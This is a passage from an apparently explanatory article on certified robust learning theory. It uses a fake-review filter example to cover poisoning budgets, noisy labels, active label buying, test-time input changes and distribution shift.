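This learner works for any number of labels and needs no training. But for each new input, it must measure the distance to every training example, so its running time grows with m.

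### One margin for all the data

The global margin also depends on the training data. It is the smallest distance from the new input or any clean training example to an input that the function labels differently. Since the clean examples aren't identified, the learner may leave out up to b training examples to make the margin as large as possible. The complexity is again 1 divided by the margin.

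Suppose the genuine reviews score 1, 2 and 3 and the fake ones score 8, 9 and 10. The seller has planted a review labelled genuine with a score of 7.5, and the new kettle review scores 7. At b = 0, the boundary must pass between 7.5 and 8, so the margin is at most 0.25 whichever label the kettle review gets, and the learner abstains.

At b = 1, the learner can leave out one review. For the label "fake", it leaves out the planted one. The closest reviews with different labels are then at 3 and 7, which allows a margin of 2. For the label "genuine", it does best to leave out the fake review at 8. The planted review and the fake one at 9 are then 1.5 apart, which allows a margin of 0.75. The output is (fake, 0.5, 1.33), so the kettle review is fake if at most one review is planted and the true margin is above 0.75.

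On a large data set, trying every set of b examples would take far too long, so Blum and Saless turn the search into a graph problem. For a given margin r, they link any two training examples that have different labels and are less than 2r apart. No function can label both correctly and keep its decision boundary at least r from each, so the learner has to leave out at least one of them. A vertex cover is a set that includes at least one example from every linked pair. Once the learner removes a vertex cover, the nearest-neighbour rule on the remaining examples has a margin of at least r. If the true margin is r, the smallest possible number of corrupt examples is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover.

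To test the label "genuine" for a new review, the learner first removes every fake review within 2r of it, then finds the smallest vertex cover for the remaining links. If the number of removed reviews plus the size of the cover is at most b, the label is possible at margin r. The learner uses binary search to find the largest such r for each label.

Gupta and colleagues based their NP-completeness proof on a hard network problem, finding the smallest vertex cover. The problem is easy with two labels, because every link joins a fake review to a genuine one, which makes the graph bipartite. In a bipartite graph, the number of nodes in the smallest vertex cover equals the number of links in the largest matching, a set of links that share no nodes. Fast algorithms can find the largest matching.

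The same reduction had already been used outside data poisoning. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, used it to find the classifier with the fewest training mistakes among those with a given smoothness. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) proposes removing as few training points as possible so that the remaining points with different labels are at least 2r apart, as a defence against small changes to test inputs. Blum and Saless added the comparison between the two possible labels of a new input, which turns the method into a certificate.

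### Three or more labels

If the filter has a third label, such as "paid but honest", links can join examples of any two labels, so the graph is no longer bipartite. Kontorovich and Weiss faced this problem when they extended the earlier classifier to more labels in *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014). They note that even approximating the smallest vertex cover of a general graph to within a factor of 1.36 is NP-hard.

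The graphs here come from distances between examples, so they might have been an easier special case. Blum and Saless prove that they are not. Their proof starts with graphs in which every node has exactly three links, for which finding the smallest vertex cover is already hard:

1. Colour the nodes with three colours so that linked nodes always differ. This takes polynomial time, apart from a trivial exception. The colours become the labels.
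2. Turn each node into a list of 0s and 1s with one entry per link. The entry is 1 if the link touches the node.
3. Count the entries in which two lists differ. Linked nodes share one link, so their lists differ in four places, while the lists of unlinked nodes differ in six.

A cutoff between four and six recovers the original graph from the distances. An algorithm that could always compute the best certificate for three labels would therefore also find the smallest vertex cover.

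The proof rules out a fast algorithm for optimal certificates, unless every problem in the class NP has one, but weaker certificates are still possible. Kontorovich and Weiss use a standard method that finds a vertex cover at most twice the smallest size, in time proportional to m². It can work by repeatedly picking a link and removing both its ends. Each picked link must contain a corrupt example, so if the method picks more than b links, the margin is impossible within the budget. The method never wrongly rules out a label, and it succeeds whenever the smallest cover has more than 2b examples. It would therefore give valid certificates for three or more labels, but could lose up to half the budget.

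### Avoiding a new training run for each input

For the global margin, most of the computation is the same for every input. Before any input arrives, the learner measures the distance between every fake review and every genuine one, and sorts these distances. The graph for any margin consists of the links up to some point in the sorted list. The learner adds the links in order of length and updates the largest matching as it goes. Each new link can enlarge the matching by at most one pair, so each update takes a single search through the graph. The learner stops when the matching has more than b pairs, because no larger margin is possible within the budget.

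Adding a review changes the stored graph only near that review. Suppose k reviews with the opposite label are close enough to it at the margin being tested. If k is greater than b, the learner rejects the margin immediately. Otherwise, it updates the stored matching with at most k searches. For large k, Blum and Saless suggest other methods, including an algorithm for matchings in changing graphs.

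This saving requires a lot of computation up front. A marketplace with 95,000 genuine reviews and 5,000 fake ones has 475 million distances to compute and sort. It does this once per training set, whereas the original learner must be retrained for each prediction. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, a short summary of the work, describes this as moving part of the computation from retraining to faster certification at test time.

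The fast algorithms rely on the structure of each measure. For other measures, Blum and Saless assume an oracle that returns the least complex function with at most b mistakes. The learner can force this function to give x a particular label by adding b + 1 copies of x with that label, much as the original learner added m + 1 copies. If the measure doesn't depend on x, the learner can do one run before any input arrives, but it still needs a new run for each input to compute c_high. Blum and Saless acknowledge that their guarantees can require a great deal of computation in general.

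One measure this oracle works for is the degree of a polynomial whose sign determines the label. On a line, the sign of a degree-d polynomial alternates at most d times. If the true degree is below c_high, the number of alternations is too, so the fast certificates for alternations are also valid for degree, though they may be weaker than the best ones.

Another complexity measure penalizes narrow intervals. Each interval of constant label adds m/(k + 1), where m is the total number of training examples and k is the number in that interval. For m = 100, an interval with 49 examples adds 2, and one with a single example adds 50. A function that makes an exception for one review therefore counts as far more complex than one with a few wide intervals, although both may have the same number of alternations. Blum and Saless give a dynamic program for this measure too, but only for attackers who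 change labels but not inputs.

### Choosing the measure

The main objection is that the guarantee depends on the measure, and different measures can certify opposite labels on the same data. Suppose the training reviews have these scores:

- genuine: 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7.1;
- fake: 3, 7.2, 7.3, 8 and 9.

The new review scores 7, and b = 1. If the learner counts alternations, it can treat the fake review at 3 as the corrupt one, which leaves a single threshold between 7.1 and 7.2. Calling the new review fake would take three alternations, so the output is (genuine, 1, 3). If the learner uses the local margin instead, the second closest fake review is at distance 0.3 and the second closest genuine one is at distance 2, so the output is (fake, 0.5, 3.33).

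Both certificates are valid, but their conditions can't both hold if at most one review is corrupt. If the true function has fewer than three alternations, the review at 3 is corrupt, and the true boundary passes within 0.2 of the new review. If the true function is constant out to just beyond 0.3 from the new review, the review at 7.1 is corrupt, and the true function has at least three alternations. Nothing in the data shows which is the case.

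Blum and Saless leave this judgement to the user, who sees both levels. A user who considers complexities of c_high or more unnatural, and believes that at most b examples are corrupt, can be confident in the label. This improves on a fixed H because the output includes the complexity at which the guarantee ends. In the earlier example of an honest customer whose reviews fell in a narrow band among the fakes, the original learner with threshold rules gave a wrong certificate and no warning. The new output for a review in that band is (fake, 1, 3). The true function has three alternations, so the guarantee does not cover it. A marketplace that is sure the true function is a threshold will still be misled, but one that thinks such bands are plausible will know not to rely on the label.

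The lower level can also suggest that the budget is too small. If the optimal learner reports c_low = 7 at b = 0, as in the table, either the true function has at least seven alternations or someone has corrupted the data. A user who finds seven implausible has reason to try a larger budget. There is no similar check on c_high, because a true function above that level could have produced the same data.

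Users can judge the levels more easily for some measures than for others. A marketplace may have a reasonable opinion on whether fake reviews occupy one range of scores or several. Judging whether a local margin complexity of 3.33 is natural is much harder, because the number depends on how the filter measures distance. Doubling all distances halves both levels without changing the label, but giving some features more weight can change which reviews are closest, and therefore the label.

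Some distances carry almost no information. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* notes that if all features are yes-or-no and the distance is the largest difference in any one feature, any two different inputs are exactly 1 apart. The local margin would then give both labels the same complexity for nearly every new input, and the learner would abstain. The paper avoids this by first converting the features into a different representation. In a certificate, the user would also have to justify that choice of representation.

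These learners compute their own labels from the training data and the measure. None of them explains or certifies the internal workings of a neural network. A marketplace that already uses a network could still compare the network's label with the learner's, and where they match, the certificate would cover the network's prediction under the same conditions.

Blum and Saless report no experiments. Their coverage theorem applies to alternations on a line, so it is unclear how often the gap between c_low and c_high would be wide enough to be useful on real data with many features.

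## Noisy data and purchased labels

All the certificates for fixed classes so far assume that some function in H labels the clean data perfectly and that labels are free. Both assumptions may fail in a marketplace, because staff who mark reviews as fake make honest mistakes and an investigator who checks reviews properly may charge for each one. Balcan and colleagues extend their theory to both cases.

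### When no function fits perfectly

Let S now be the sample before tampering, with the honest mistakes still in it. The user chooses a tolerance ν and treats any function in H that is wrong on at most a fraction ν of S as a possible best description of the data. A learner is ν-tolerably robustly-reliable if an output of (y, η) for an input x implies that

h(x) = y for every h in H with error at most ν on S,

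whenever the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of S. Setting ν = 0 gives back the original definition. If two functions within the tolerance disagree on x, the learner has to abstain on x even when nobody has tampered with anything.

The learner keeps all functions with error at most η + ν on S' and certifies x at the largest η for which they agree on x. Tampering with ηm examples can add at most ηm mistakes to any function's total, so every function within the tolerance stays in the set. In practice, the learner does the same two training runs as before and subtracts ν from the budget. A budget of 0.17 from the original learner covers wrong labels of any origin, and ν is the part reserved for labels that are wrong without tampering.

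In the earlier example of 100 training reviews, the true threshold lies between reviews 40 and 41, and the kettle review falls between 60 and 61. If staff wrongly marked two fake reviews, numbers 50 and 55, as genuine, the true rule makes 2 mistakes, and the best rule that calls the kettle review genuine makes 18 instead of 20. The original learner would issue a certificate of 0.17. If the marketplace sets ν = 0.02, the new learner outputs (fake, 0.15).

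The budget was 0.19 without noise, so the two honest mistakes reduced it by four corruptions. Two of the four are lost because the mistakes favour the rival rule, and the other two because of the subtraction. If staff had mislabelled reviews 20 and 80 instead, the rival rule would make 22 mistakes and the budget would still be 0.19.

Balcan and colleagues also find the exact limit for this guarantee:

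certified region at η = agreement region of {h in H : h has error at most 2η + ν on S}.

The proof follows the one for perfect data, except that h* is now any function with error at most ν on S. The disputed examples are now up to 2ηm of those that h* gets right and a rival gets wrong, and the attacker again relabels half of them.

In the kettle example, the true rule gets 18 reviews right that the rival gets wrong. If the seller relabels eight of them, both rules make ten mistakes on S', and under either rule these could be two honest mistakes plus eight corrupted labels. The learner can't certify either label at a budget of eight, so the assured budget is seven, compared with nine on perfect data.

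### How much coverage the noise costs

Coverage falls only slightly when mistakes are scattered and ν is well chosen. Suppose scores are spread evenly, each label is wrong with probability 2%, η = 5%, and ν = 2%. A threshold that differs from the true one on a share r of reviews has an error rate of 0.02 + 0.96r. The limit 2η + ν is 12%, which allows r up to 10.4%, so coverage on a large sample is about 79%, compared with 80% without noise.

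A random sample can contain more mistakes than the underlying rate, though, and the learner has to allow for that. Let ν* be the error rate of the best function in H over the whole distribution. Balcan and colleagues run the learner with tolerance 2ν* on a sample of order (v + ln(1/γ))/ν*², which is about 10,000 reviews in this example if γ = 5% and the hidden constant is 1. With probability at least 1 − γ, every certificate then agrees with every function in H whose error on the distribution is at most ν*. Expected coverage is at least

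(1 − 2γ) · Pr[all functions with error at most 2η + 3ν* on the distribution agree on x].

For the thresholds, the error limit rises to 16% and the probability falls to 71%. Much of that loss comes from setting the tolerance at 2ν* for convenience. With more data, a tolerance slightly above ν* is enough, and coverage approaches 79%. A learner that is ν-tolerant with probability 1 − γ can't do much better. Balcan and colleagues prove a matching upper limit with radius 2η + ν − ε, plus 2γ + 3δ to allow for chance failures.

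### A certified label can be wrong

The new guarantee is weaker in one important way, because it ensures only that the prediction agrees with the good functions in H, which may all be wrong about x. Whether this matters depends on why no function in H fits the data.

If the marketplace's staff get 2% of labels wrong but the true labels follow a threshold, h* labels every review correctly, so a certificate still guarantees a correct prediction. If the labels are all accurate but 2% of reviews are honest ones that score like fakes, the filter may wrongly certify one of them as fake even without an attacker, as with the honest customer in the earlier example.

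On randomly drawn reviews, the rate of certified mistakes of this kind can't exceed the best rule's error rate, which is 2% here. This limit doesn't apply to reviews that a seller chooses. If the seller can write a fake review that scores below every plausible threshold, the filter will certify it as genuine even if the seller uses none of the poisoning budget.

The learner must also be given ν, because it can't be determined from the data. When the best rule makes ten mistakes on S', the attacker may have planted none of them or eight of them. Guessing too low doesn't necessarily invalidate a certificate, because only the total allowance for noise and corruption, ν + η, matters. If the marketplace sets ν = 2% and the true rule is wrong on 4% of the clean sample, a certificate for η = 5% still holds as long as the attacker corrupted at most 3%. Guessing too high reduces coverage. In the example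 with evenly spread scores, ν = 5% would reduce it from 79% to 73%.

Work on noisy data without attackers offers a way to avoid ν. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (Gelbhart and El-Yaniv, 2017) studies classifiers that must match the best function in H on every input they accept. A rule called LESS finds the function with the fewest training mistakes, keeps every function whose error is within a margin of that minimum, and answers where they all agree. The margin covers sampling error, so the best function is very likely to be in the set, and nobody has to specify its error in advance.

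The same idea works against an attacker if the margin is 2η. Tampering can raise the error of the best function on S by at most η and lower a competitor's by at most η, so the best function stays within 2η of the minimum on S'. For the kettle review with the two mislabelled fakes, the minimum is 2 mistakes and the rival makes 18. The learner can certify a budget of 7, because 2 + 2 × 7 is below 18 and 2 + 2 × 8 is not. A learner that knows ν can certify a budget of 15.

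A learner can be deterministic here because it can abstain. Chornomaz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single input whose label is a coin toss. If the tosses split almost evenly, changing a few records reverses the majority, so an attacker who has seen the next toss can make a deterministic learner predict the opposite. Their own learner picks a function at random, with better-fitting functions more likely. A ν-tolerant learner instead abstains when ν is close to 50%, because "always heads" and "always tails" are both within the tolerance.

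### Labels that cost money

In active learning, the learner sees a large pool of unlabelled inputs and chooses which labels to buy. Balcan and colleagues give the examples of translation into a rare language, where experts are expensive, and a company that charges for each label in its proprietary data. In the marketplace example, the pool consists of m reviews, and an investigator charges for each review they label.

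Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that, on data without an attacker, abstaining learners like theirs can have a rapidly shrinking rejection rate exactly when the disagreement coefficient is small, and exactly when a matching active learner needs exponentially fewer labels (up to a term proportional to the noise). Abstention and label buying are connected because, if all the remaining candidate functions agree on a review, its label will not help to choose between them, so there is no reason to pay for it.

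Buying only a few labels is risky when there is an attacker. In a pool of 100,000 reviews, a seller with η = 1% can corrupt 1,000, which could include every label the learner buys. If the learner is deterministic, the seller can work out beforehand which labels it will buy.

Such a learner needs more than 2ηm labels before it can certify a prediction on a test input where two functions in H disagree. If it buys fewer, the seller can again split the disputed labels evenly between the two functions, and the learner can't rule out either. So large savings are possible only if η is small.

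The active learner of Balcan and colleagues is nevertheless very simple. The user fixes η in advance, and V, the set of surviving functions, starts as all of H. For each review in the pool, in order, the learner does the following:

1. If all functions in V agree on the review, skip it.
2. Otherwise, buy its label.
3. Remove from V every function that has now made more than ηm mistakes on the labels bought so far.

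At the end, the learner certifies an input at level η if all the functions left in V agree on it, and abstains otherwise.

Assume again that h* fits the clean data perfectly. Then it makes at most ηm mistakes, so it never leaves V and every certificate is correct. The argument uses no probability, only the total number of corruptions, so it also covers a seller who decides whether to tamper with each label when the learner asks for it.

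Skipping labels does not reduce coverage. Suppose a function h differs from h* on more than 2ηm clean examples. The attacker can have changed at most ηm of these, so more than ηm remain in the pool with their correct labels, and h is wrong on all of them. While h and h* are both in V, the learner buys every label on which they differ. It therefore either buys all of these labels and removes h, or skips some because h has already left V. The functions left in V at the end all lie within 2η of h*, so the learner certifies the largest region that a learner with every label could certify.

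### How many labels it buys

The same counting, applied partway through the pool, shows how quickly the purchases thin out. After t reviews, every function left in V differs from h* on at most 2ηm of the first t clean reviews, which is a fraction 2ηm/t. For a random sample, uniform convergence turns this into a distance on the distribution of at most

4ηm/t + α_t, where α_t is of order [v ln(t/v) + ln(1/δ)]/t.

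By the definition of the disagreement coefficient, the next clean review then needs a label with probability at most θ times this distance. For the first 4ηm reviews the bound exceeds 1, so the learner may have to buy everything. After that the probability falls like 1/t, and adding it up over the rest of the pool contributes a logarithm. The attacker can also place up to ηm corrupted reviews where the learner will pay for them. In total, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of labels is at most of order

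θ · [ηm + v ln(m/v) + ln(1/δ)] · ln(min{m, 1/η}),

or θηm + θv without the logarithms.

We can calculate the count directly for thresholds. For the table, we assume 100,000 reviews with evenly spread scores and a true threshold in the middle. The fourth column is an upper limit from the argument above, and a real attack may not reach it.

| Budget η | Corrupted reviews | Labels bought, no attack | Upper limit under attack | Coverage |
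|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,400 | 2,700 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9,800 | 17,900 | 96% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 33,000 | 57,200 | 80% |

A learner that buys all the labels would pay for 100,000 in every row and could not guarantee any more coverage. If the seller is limited to 100 fake reviews, the learner needs few extra labels for a larger pool. For a million reviews, it buys about 1,900. If the number of fakes grows with the pool, the number of labels it buys grows too.

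Buying fewer labels may not reduce computing time. For a general class, deciding whether V agrees on a review takes the same kind of forced training run as a certificate does. The learner could need a run for every review in the pool, including those whose labels it never buys.

Raising the mistake limit from ηm to (η + ν)m allows for non-adversarial noise. Every function with error at most ν on S then survives, and an extension of the counting argument shows that all survivors are within 2η + 2ν of any such function. At η = 0.1%, tolerating random label errors at a rate of 2% would raise the number of purchased labels in the table from 1,400 to about 17,000.

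*Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) certifies individual predictions from a small number of purchased labels. The method represents each image as a point and assumes that a classifier's scores can't change too fast with distance. Each labelled image then rules out every class but its own for nearby images, and the method makes a prediction only where one class remains. It obtained certificates on two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

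Khosravani certifies agreement among the classifiers consistent with the purchased labels, and has no corruption budget. One false label can therefore rule out the true class for every image near it. The method's main strategy for choosing which labels to purchase uses only the positions of the images, so an attacker who knows those positions could predict every purchase.

### Purchases the attacker can't foresee

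If the attacker must corrupt the pool before the learner chooses from it at random, the attacker can no longer target the labels that the learner will buy. A random draw from the pool is corrupt with probability at most η, no matter which examples the attacker corrupted. For an algorithm that uses only random draws, tampering therefore looks like ordinary noise at a rate of η.

This lets Balcan and colleagues use an existing active learner for noisy data, which Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni published in 2007. For each new input, the learner compares the best function that calls the input positive with the best one that calls it negative, and requests the label only if their error rates are close. With high probability, the learner returns a function ĥ whose error on the pool is at most η + ε.

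The certificate then needs no further labels. Since h* has error at most η on the pool, it differs from ĥ on at most a 2η + ε fraction of the pool. The learner certifies x if all functions within this distance of ĥ agree on x, which it can check using the unlabelled pool. With probability at least 1 − δ over the learner's random choices, all of its certificates are simultaneously correct.

The number of labels is at most of order

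θ · ((η + ε)/ε)² · [v ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] · ln(1/ε),

which doesn't depend on m. The pool could grow from 100,000 reviews to a billion without raising this bound. Precision is expensive, however. If ε equals η, the squared factor is 4, and if ε is a tenth of η, it is 121.

The certified region also gets smaller. A function within 2η + ε of ĥ can be up to 4η + 2ε from h* on the pool, and up to 5η + 2ε from it on the clean sample. So the theorem guarantees certificates only where all functions within 5η + 2ε of h* agree, while for the deterministic learner the radius is only 2η. For thresholds and a very small ε, guaranteed coverage falls from 96% to 90% at η = 1%, and from 80% to 50% at η = 5%.

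That is a poor trade unless the pool is much larger than the theorems require. Balcan and colleagues note that with a pool of about the required size, the two learners buy similar numbers of labels, up to logarithmic factors. The random learner's guarantee also depends on the order of events. If a seller can bribe the investigator after a review comes up for checking, the seller knows which labels the learner is buying, and only the deterministic learner's guarantee still holds.

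For linear rules on inputs spread evenly over a ball, θ is of order √d. If ε is about as large as η, the random learner needs exponentially fewer labels, as a function of ε, than a learner that buys them all. If ε is much smaller than η, it needs fewer labels by a factor of about 1/(√d·η), ignoring constants and logarithms. With η = 1%, this factor is about 33 for d = 9 but only about 3 for d = 1,000.

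Newer active learners can reduce the number of labels needed, because the certificate works with any algorithm that finds a function with low error on the pool. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removes θ from the leading term of the label count for every class. With 1,000 coordinates, where θ is between about 25 and 99, this could reduce the label count substantially, but it would not enlarge the certified region.

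## When test inputs are altered or come from elsewhere

Even if the marketplace keeps its training data clean, the seller can reword the review that the filter classifies until it looks less suspicious. Next month's reviews may also differ from the training reviews without any attack. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) adapted robustly-reliable learners to both cases in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*.

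### A radius instead of a budget

In a test-time attack, the attacker sees the trained classifier and a test input x, and replaces x with another input z. The learner receives only z and outputs a label and a reliability radius. The label is correct if h* is in H and the attacker moved the input by less than that radius. A radius of 0 guarantees only that the label is correct for z itself, and −1 again means abstention.

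Balcan and colleagues use η both for a fraction of the training data and for the radius, which is a distance between two inputs, so we write ρ for the distance. The user decides how to measure it and has to judge how far an attacker could have moved an input.

### Two meanings of "correct"

Suppose the genuine training reviews score 4 or less and the fake ones score 4.5 or more. The seller's fake review originally scores 5, and rewording lowers its score to 3.5. Every threshold rule that fits the training data labels the original version as fake and the reworded version as genuine.

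Whether "genuine" is now a mistake depends on what the filter is for. A filter for abusive language should judge the text as it stands, because a writer who takes out the insults has solved the problem. A filter for paid reviews should give the label of the original, because rewording doesn't make a paid review honest. Balcan and colleagues find the largest region that any learner can certify under each reading:

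| Label that counts | Inputs z that a learner can certify at radius ρ |
|---|---|
| True label of z | All functions that fit S agree on z. The radius is then unlimited. |
| True label of the original x | All functions that fit S give the same label to every input within ρ of z. |
| True label of x, when attackers alter only inputs labelled 0 | If the label is 0, all functions that fit S agree on z, and the radius is unlimited. If it is 1, the condition in the row above applies. |

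If the filter has to label the text as it stands, the review with score 3.5 gets an unlimited radius. If it has to give the original's label, the radius is 0.5, because an original with a score between 4 and 4.5 could have had either label. The seller moved the review's score by 1.5, so the certificate doesn't cover the change. A review with score 1 would get a radius of 3.

No learner can do better, for much the same reason as with poisoning. If two functions that fit S disagree on some input within ρ of z, the attacker may have started from that input, and either function could be the true one. If all functions that fit S agree on every nearby input but some of those inputs have a different label from z, the learner can't tell which label the original input had.

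The last row of the table covers attackers who want only one of the two labels. Balcan and colleagues give the example of loan applications, where someone who already qualifies has no reason to alter their application. Similarly, nobody in the marketplace disguises a genuine review. A certified "fake" label therefore holds no matter how much the seller altered the review, and only a "genuine" label needs a radius.

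The paper also considers attackers who can't change the true label, for example because they can only alter a picture too slightly for people to notice. If no possible alteration changes the true label, z and x always have the same one, and the readings coincide.

Most earlier certificates against test-time attacks are stability certificates, which guarantee only that the prediction stays the same for all inputs within some distance. A reliability radius is instead a correctness certificate under either reading.

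### Computing the radius

For linear rules and the original input's label, the radius is the distance from z to the nearest point in the disagreement region. To find it, the learner searches for a point z' as close to z as possible and two linear rules that both fit the data but label z' differently.

The conference version of the paper by Balcan and colleagues wrongly describes this as a quadratic program with linear constraints, which a computer could solve efficiently. The requirement that the two rules disagree multiplies unknowns together, so that constraint isn't linear. The printed constraints also allow both weight vectors to be zero, which would make every radius zero. The current version fixes the length of the vectors at 1 and describes the task only as a non-linear optimization problem. A general-purpose solver may miss the nearest point on such a problem and report a radius too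 large to guarantee anything.

If the distribution is log-concave, the learner can avoid the search by using a margin test like the one for poisoned data. The learner certifies radius ρ if z is at least C₁αε√d + ρ from the learned boundary and has length below α√d − ρ, where ε is the sampling error. The test still requires a valid value for C₁.

### How many inputs stay certified after an attack

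The radius measures how far a user can trust one prediction. To predict how well the filter will hold up, a marketplace also has to account for the attacker's choice of z, since the attacker can move an input to a place where the learner abstains. Balcan and colleagues therefore define the safely-reliable region as the set of inputs x for which the learner issues a radius of at least ρ₂ even after an attacker has moved x by up to ρ₁. This region plays the same role as the assured budget did for poisoning.

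They bound its size for linear rules whose boundary passes through the centre of an isotropic log-concave distribution, with ordinary straight-line distance. Given a clean sample of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², the region's probability is at least the following, with probability at least 1 − δ:

| Label that counts | Lower bound on the safely-reliable region | ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 0.05, very large sample |
|---|---|---:|
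| True label of z | 1 − 2ρ₁ − Õ(√d·ε) | 90% |
| True label of x | 1 − 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂) − Õ(√d·ε) | 80% |
| True label of x, attackers alter only label 0 | 1 − (ρ₁ + ρ₂) − Õ(√d·ε) | 90% |

(The root covers only d, as the last line of the proof confirms.)

The rules that fit the sample are all within an angle of order ε of the true one, so they disagree only on inputs in a narrow strip around the true boundary, or on unusually long inputs. An input moved by ρ₁ stays outside the strip if it started at least ρ₁ away from it, so the proof widens the strip by ρ₁ on each side. The density of distances from the boundary is at most 1, so this adds at most 2ρ₁ to the probability that an input falls in the strip. If predictions are judged against the original input's label, the altered input also needs a margin of ρ₂. If attackers alter only one class, inputs on one side of the boundary need a margin of ρ₁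 and those on the other side need ρ₂, so the added probability is at most ρ₁ + ρ₂.

Moving an input a given distance has the same effect in any number of dimensions, but in high dimensions that distance is a smaller fraction of a typical input's length. With 1,000 coordinates, a typical input has length about 32 and usually lies within about 1 of the boundary. A move of 0.05 is then less than 0.2% of the input's length. An attacker who can change an input by a few percent of its length can move most inputs across the boundary.

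Balcan and colleagues prove a similar bound for curved boundaries, on inputs with d + 1 coordinates and a density between two positive constants. The term for a move of ρ₁ is then at most 2b(C + 1)ρ₁, where b is the upper limit on the density and C limits the boundary's steepness. Steepness matters because a sideways move can also cross a steep boundary. The sampling term is of order ε^(α/(d+α)), where α measures the smoothness of the boundary and must be greater than d.

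The sample size in that theorem is proportional to the VC dimension, which is infinite for this class because tiny ripples in a boundary can separate any number of points at the same height in every possible way. Getting a finite sample size would require replacing the step of the proof that uses the VC dimension with a convergence argument that uses the input distribution.

### Certificates for inputs from another distribution

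Now suppose that the test inputs are unaltered but come from a distribution Q that differs from the training distribution P, and that the same function h* labels both. The learner certifies an input if all functions that fit S agree on it. Because h* is one of those functions, the label they agree on is correct wherever the input came from. A certificate is therefore as valid under Q as under P, and only coverage changes.

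To measure coverage under Q, Balcan and colleagues modify the disagreement coefficient. Let A_P(r) be the agreement region of all functions in H that differ from h* with probability at most r under P. The P-to-Q disagreement coefficient is

Θ = sup over r ≥ ε of Pr_Q[x ∉ A_P(r)] / r.

So P determines which functions are still candidates, and Q determines how often their disagreements matter. If P = Q, this is the ordinary coefficient θ. With a clean sample of order (v + ln(1/δ))/ε², expected coverage under Q is at least

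1 − Θε − δ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H that fits S differs from h* with probability at most ε under P.
2. The learner then certifies all of A_P(ε), and by the definition of Θ, at most a share Θε of inputs from Q lie outside it.
3. In the remaining cases coverage might be zero, which lowers the average by at most δ.

Suppose the true threshold is 0.5 and the training scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, perhaps because sellers have learned to write borderline reviews. Thresholds within r of the true one disagree on an interval that has probability 2r under P. Scores in this interval are five times as dense under Q, so the interval has probability 10r for r up to 0.1. The coefficient rises from θ = 2 to Θ = 10.

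For thresholds, 10,000 clean examples and δ = 5%, the classical bound for functions that fit the data perfectly gives an ε of about 0.3%. So even under this shift, the learner certifies at least 97% of the borderline reviews with probability at least 95%.

A shift can also increase coverage. In an example from the paper, the threshold is 0, the training inputs are spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, and the test inputs between −1 and 1. The coefficient falls from 2 to 1 because half of the test inputs are farther from the threshold than any training input.

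### When training and test data don't overlap

Many older results bound the error under Q by the error under P plus some distance between the two distributions. If the distributions have no inputs in common, several standard distances take their maximum value of 1, so the bounds guarantee nothing. A learner can still certify predictions in this case, because data that determine the values of a function in H on some inputs may also determine its values on others.

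Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with training inputs on a sphere of radius 1, test inputs on a sphere of radius 2, and linear rules whose boundary passes through the shared centre. Such a rule gives the same label to an input and to the point twice as far out in the same direction. The rules therefore disagree on the same share of both spheres, and Θ = θ.

But if the training and test data don't overlap, the learner may also be unable to certify any predictions. Suppose one feature is zero in every training review and nonzero in every test review. The training data then put no limit on that feature's weight, so linear rules that fit the data can give any test review either label, and coverage is zero.

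The learner also relies more on the assumption that h* is in H when the test inputs are far from the training data. If every review next month scores above all the training reviews, a filter with threshold rules will certify them all as fake. But honest reviews might score that high for a new reason that no training example could have revealed.

### Bounds for broader families

For linear rules, the appendix bounds Θ when P and Q are both isotropic and nearly log-concave. A β-log-concave density may fall below the log-concave requirement by a factor of e^(−β), and the theorem allows β up to 1/(56⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉). The coefficient is then of order

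d^(1/2 + β₂/(2 ln 2)) · log(d/ε),

where β₂ is the value for Q. "Nearly" is strict here: with 1,000 coordinates, β can't exceed 1/560, and the extra power of d adds less than 1% to the bound. So the shift hardly costs more than √d and a logarithm, as long as Q has the same mean and spread as P.

The paper also allows Q to be an isotropic s-concave distribution with s between −1/(2d + 3) and 0, a family that includes some heavy-tailed distributions. At the heavy-tailed end of that range, the bound on Θ grows like ε^(−1/(d+3)) instead of logarithmically, but the lost coverage, Θε, still goes to zero as the sample grows.

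For curved boundaries, P's density must be at least a times some smooth function g, and Q's density at most b times the same g. The lost coverage is then of order b(ε/a)^(α/(d+α)). The condition on P ensures that training examples reach everywhere that test inputs do, and the condition on Q prevents the test inputs from crowding around the boundary. With two coordinates (d = 1), α = 2, ε = 0.1% and a = b = 1, the lost coverage is about 1%, ignoring the hidden constant. As before, the sample size needs a separate argument, because the VC dimension is infinite.

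The paper also combines altered inputs with a change of mean. If Q has the same covariance as P but its mean has moved by a vector μ, the safely-reliable region for the true label of z has probability at least

1 − 2(ρ₁ + ‖μ‖) − Õ(√d·ε).

The published bound treats the shift as if an attacker had moved every input by ‖μ‖, so it is useless once ‖μ‖ reaches 0.5. The same geometry gives a much better bound. A strip around the true boundary has probability at most its width, wherever the mean of Q is. The shift matters only because it can make inputs longer, and longer inputs need a strip that is wider by an amount of order ε‖μ‖. The loss due to the shift is therefore of order ε‖μ‖ instead of 2‖μ‖. With ε = 0.1%, the loss from a shift of length 1 is a fraction of a percent, up to a constant.

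### Poisoned training data and shifted test inputs

Neither this paper nor *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* states a result for poisoning and distribution shift together, but one follows from the two. With poisoned data, the certified region at budget η contains A_P(2η + ε) with probability at least 1 − δ, as before. This is a statement about sets of inputs, so it doesn't depend on where the test inputs come from. By the definition of Θ, coverage under Q is then at least

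1 − Θ(2η + ε).

In the example with borderline reviews, η = 1% and ε = 0.1% give a coverage of 1 − 10 × 0.021, or 79%, compared with about 96% without the shift. The upper limit A_P(2η − ε) extends to the shifted distribution in the same way, so no learner can certify more than 81% of these reviews. If the attacker controls 5% of the training data, the limit falls to 1%, although the same learner would certify about 80% of reviews drawn from P.

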